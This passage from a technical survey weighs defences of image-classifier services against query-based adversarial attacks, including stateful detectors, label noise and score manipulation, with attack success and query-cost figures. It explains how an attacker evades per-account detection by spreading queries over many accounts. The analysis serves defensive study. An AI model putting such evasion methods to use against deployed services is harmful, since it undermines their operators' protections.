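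An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. If the 1,752 queries that HopSkipJump needed in the ResNet-50 test were divided among 100 accounts, each would send fewer than 18. The detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner needed about 52 queries to detect an attack, so it would miss this one if it examined each account separately. Blacklight compares fingerprints across the whole service, so its detection doesn't depend on which account sent a query.

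*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a defence that flags accounts with many queries close to the decision boundary, where the model's top two classes have nearly equal probabilities. An attacker can avoid being flagged by spreading these queries across enough accounts. A service could make this harder by adding up such queries, along with any violations, across accounts that share payment details or network addresses.

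This kind of monitoring would also link unrelated accounts. Thousands of people may upload the same popular picture, cropped or compressed slightly differently, and an office or a university may send all its traffic from one address. The service would also have to keep records that connect its customers to one another. The published tests use collections of photographs and simulated attacks, so they give little idea of how often harmless accounts would be linked.

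### Adding noise to the answers

Instead of detecting an attack, a service can make its answers less reliable. Suppose it replaces a share *p* of the labels at random, so that a probe near the boundary gives the wrong indication with probability *p*. In HopSkipJump's average of random probes, the part that points along the boundary's normal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*p*, while the random part stays the same. To get an equally good estimate, the attacker needs

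1/(1 − 2*p*)²

times as many probes. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, this is 1.6 times as many. It is 4 times as many if a quarter are wrong, and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

Ordinary customers receive the same wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are changed, the accuracy of a 76 percent accurate classifier drops to about 57 percent, while the attacker's costs only quadruple. At the 2023 prices, an attack that would otherwise take 10,000 queries would then cost at most $60 instead of $15.

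Adding noise to the image before classification is a better trade-off, because it changes labels mainly near the decision boundary, where an attacker sends most of the probes. It still reduces accuracy. On CaffeNet, random perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000, or about 5 levels per pixel value, changed 10 percent of the labels, though some of those labels may already have been wrong. The randomised defence of Głuch and Urbanke can also reduce accuracy, and it guarantees very little protection for images.

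In their CIFAR-10 tests, Shen and colleagues included a defence that adds random noise to each image. The table shows success rates and average queries under the L2 limit. Attacks could use up to 4,000 queries per image, and failures count as 4,000 queries in the average.

| Attack | No defence | Queries | Noise added | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 100% | 4 | 100% | 31 |
| HybridAttack | 100% | 60 | 99.9% | 234 |
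| QEBA, with surrogates | 100% | 585 | 98.7% | 1,103 |
| BAODS | 100% | 350 | 92.6% | 1,900 |
| Prism | 99.6% | 121 | 37.2% | 2,667 |

All five attacks used surrogates. Noise slowed all of them, but Prism was the only one it stopped on most images. It raised DSA's average number of queries about eightfold to 31, which still cost less than 5 cents.

A service that returns scores can alter them without changing the labels. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, adjust the scores to mislead attackers who use them to choose the next step. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network against the Square attack, which relies on scores, with an L-infinity limit of 8 levels and 2,500 queries per image. The network kept an accuracy of 80.59 percent, compared with 67.44 percent for adversarial training, the best earlier defence in their tests. They report no loss of accuracy on ordinary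 images. But if the labels stay the same, so does the decision boundary, and the defence does not hinder attacks that use only the labels.
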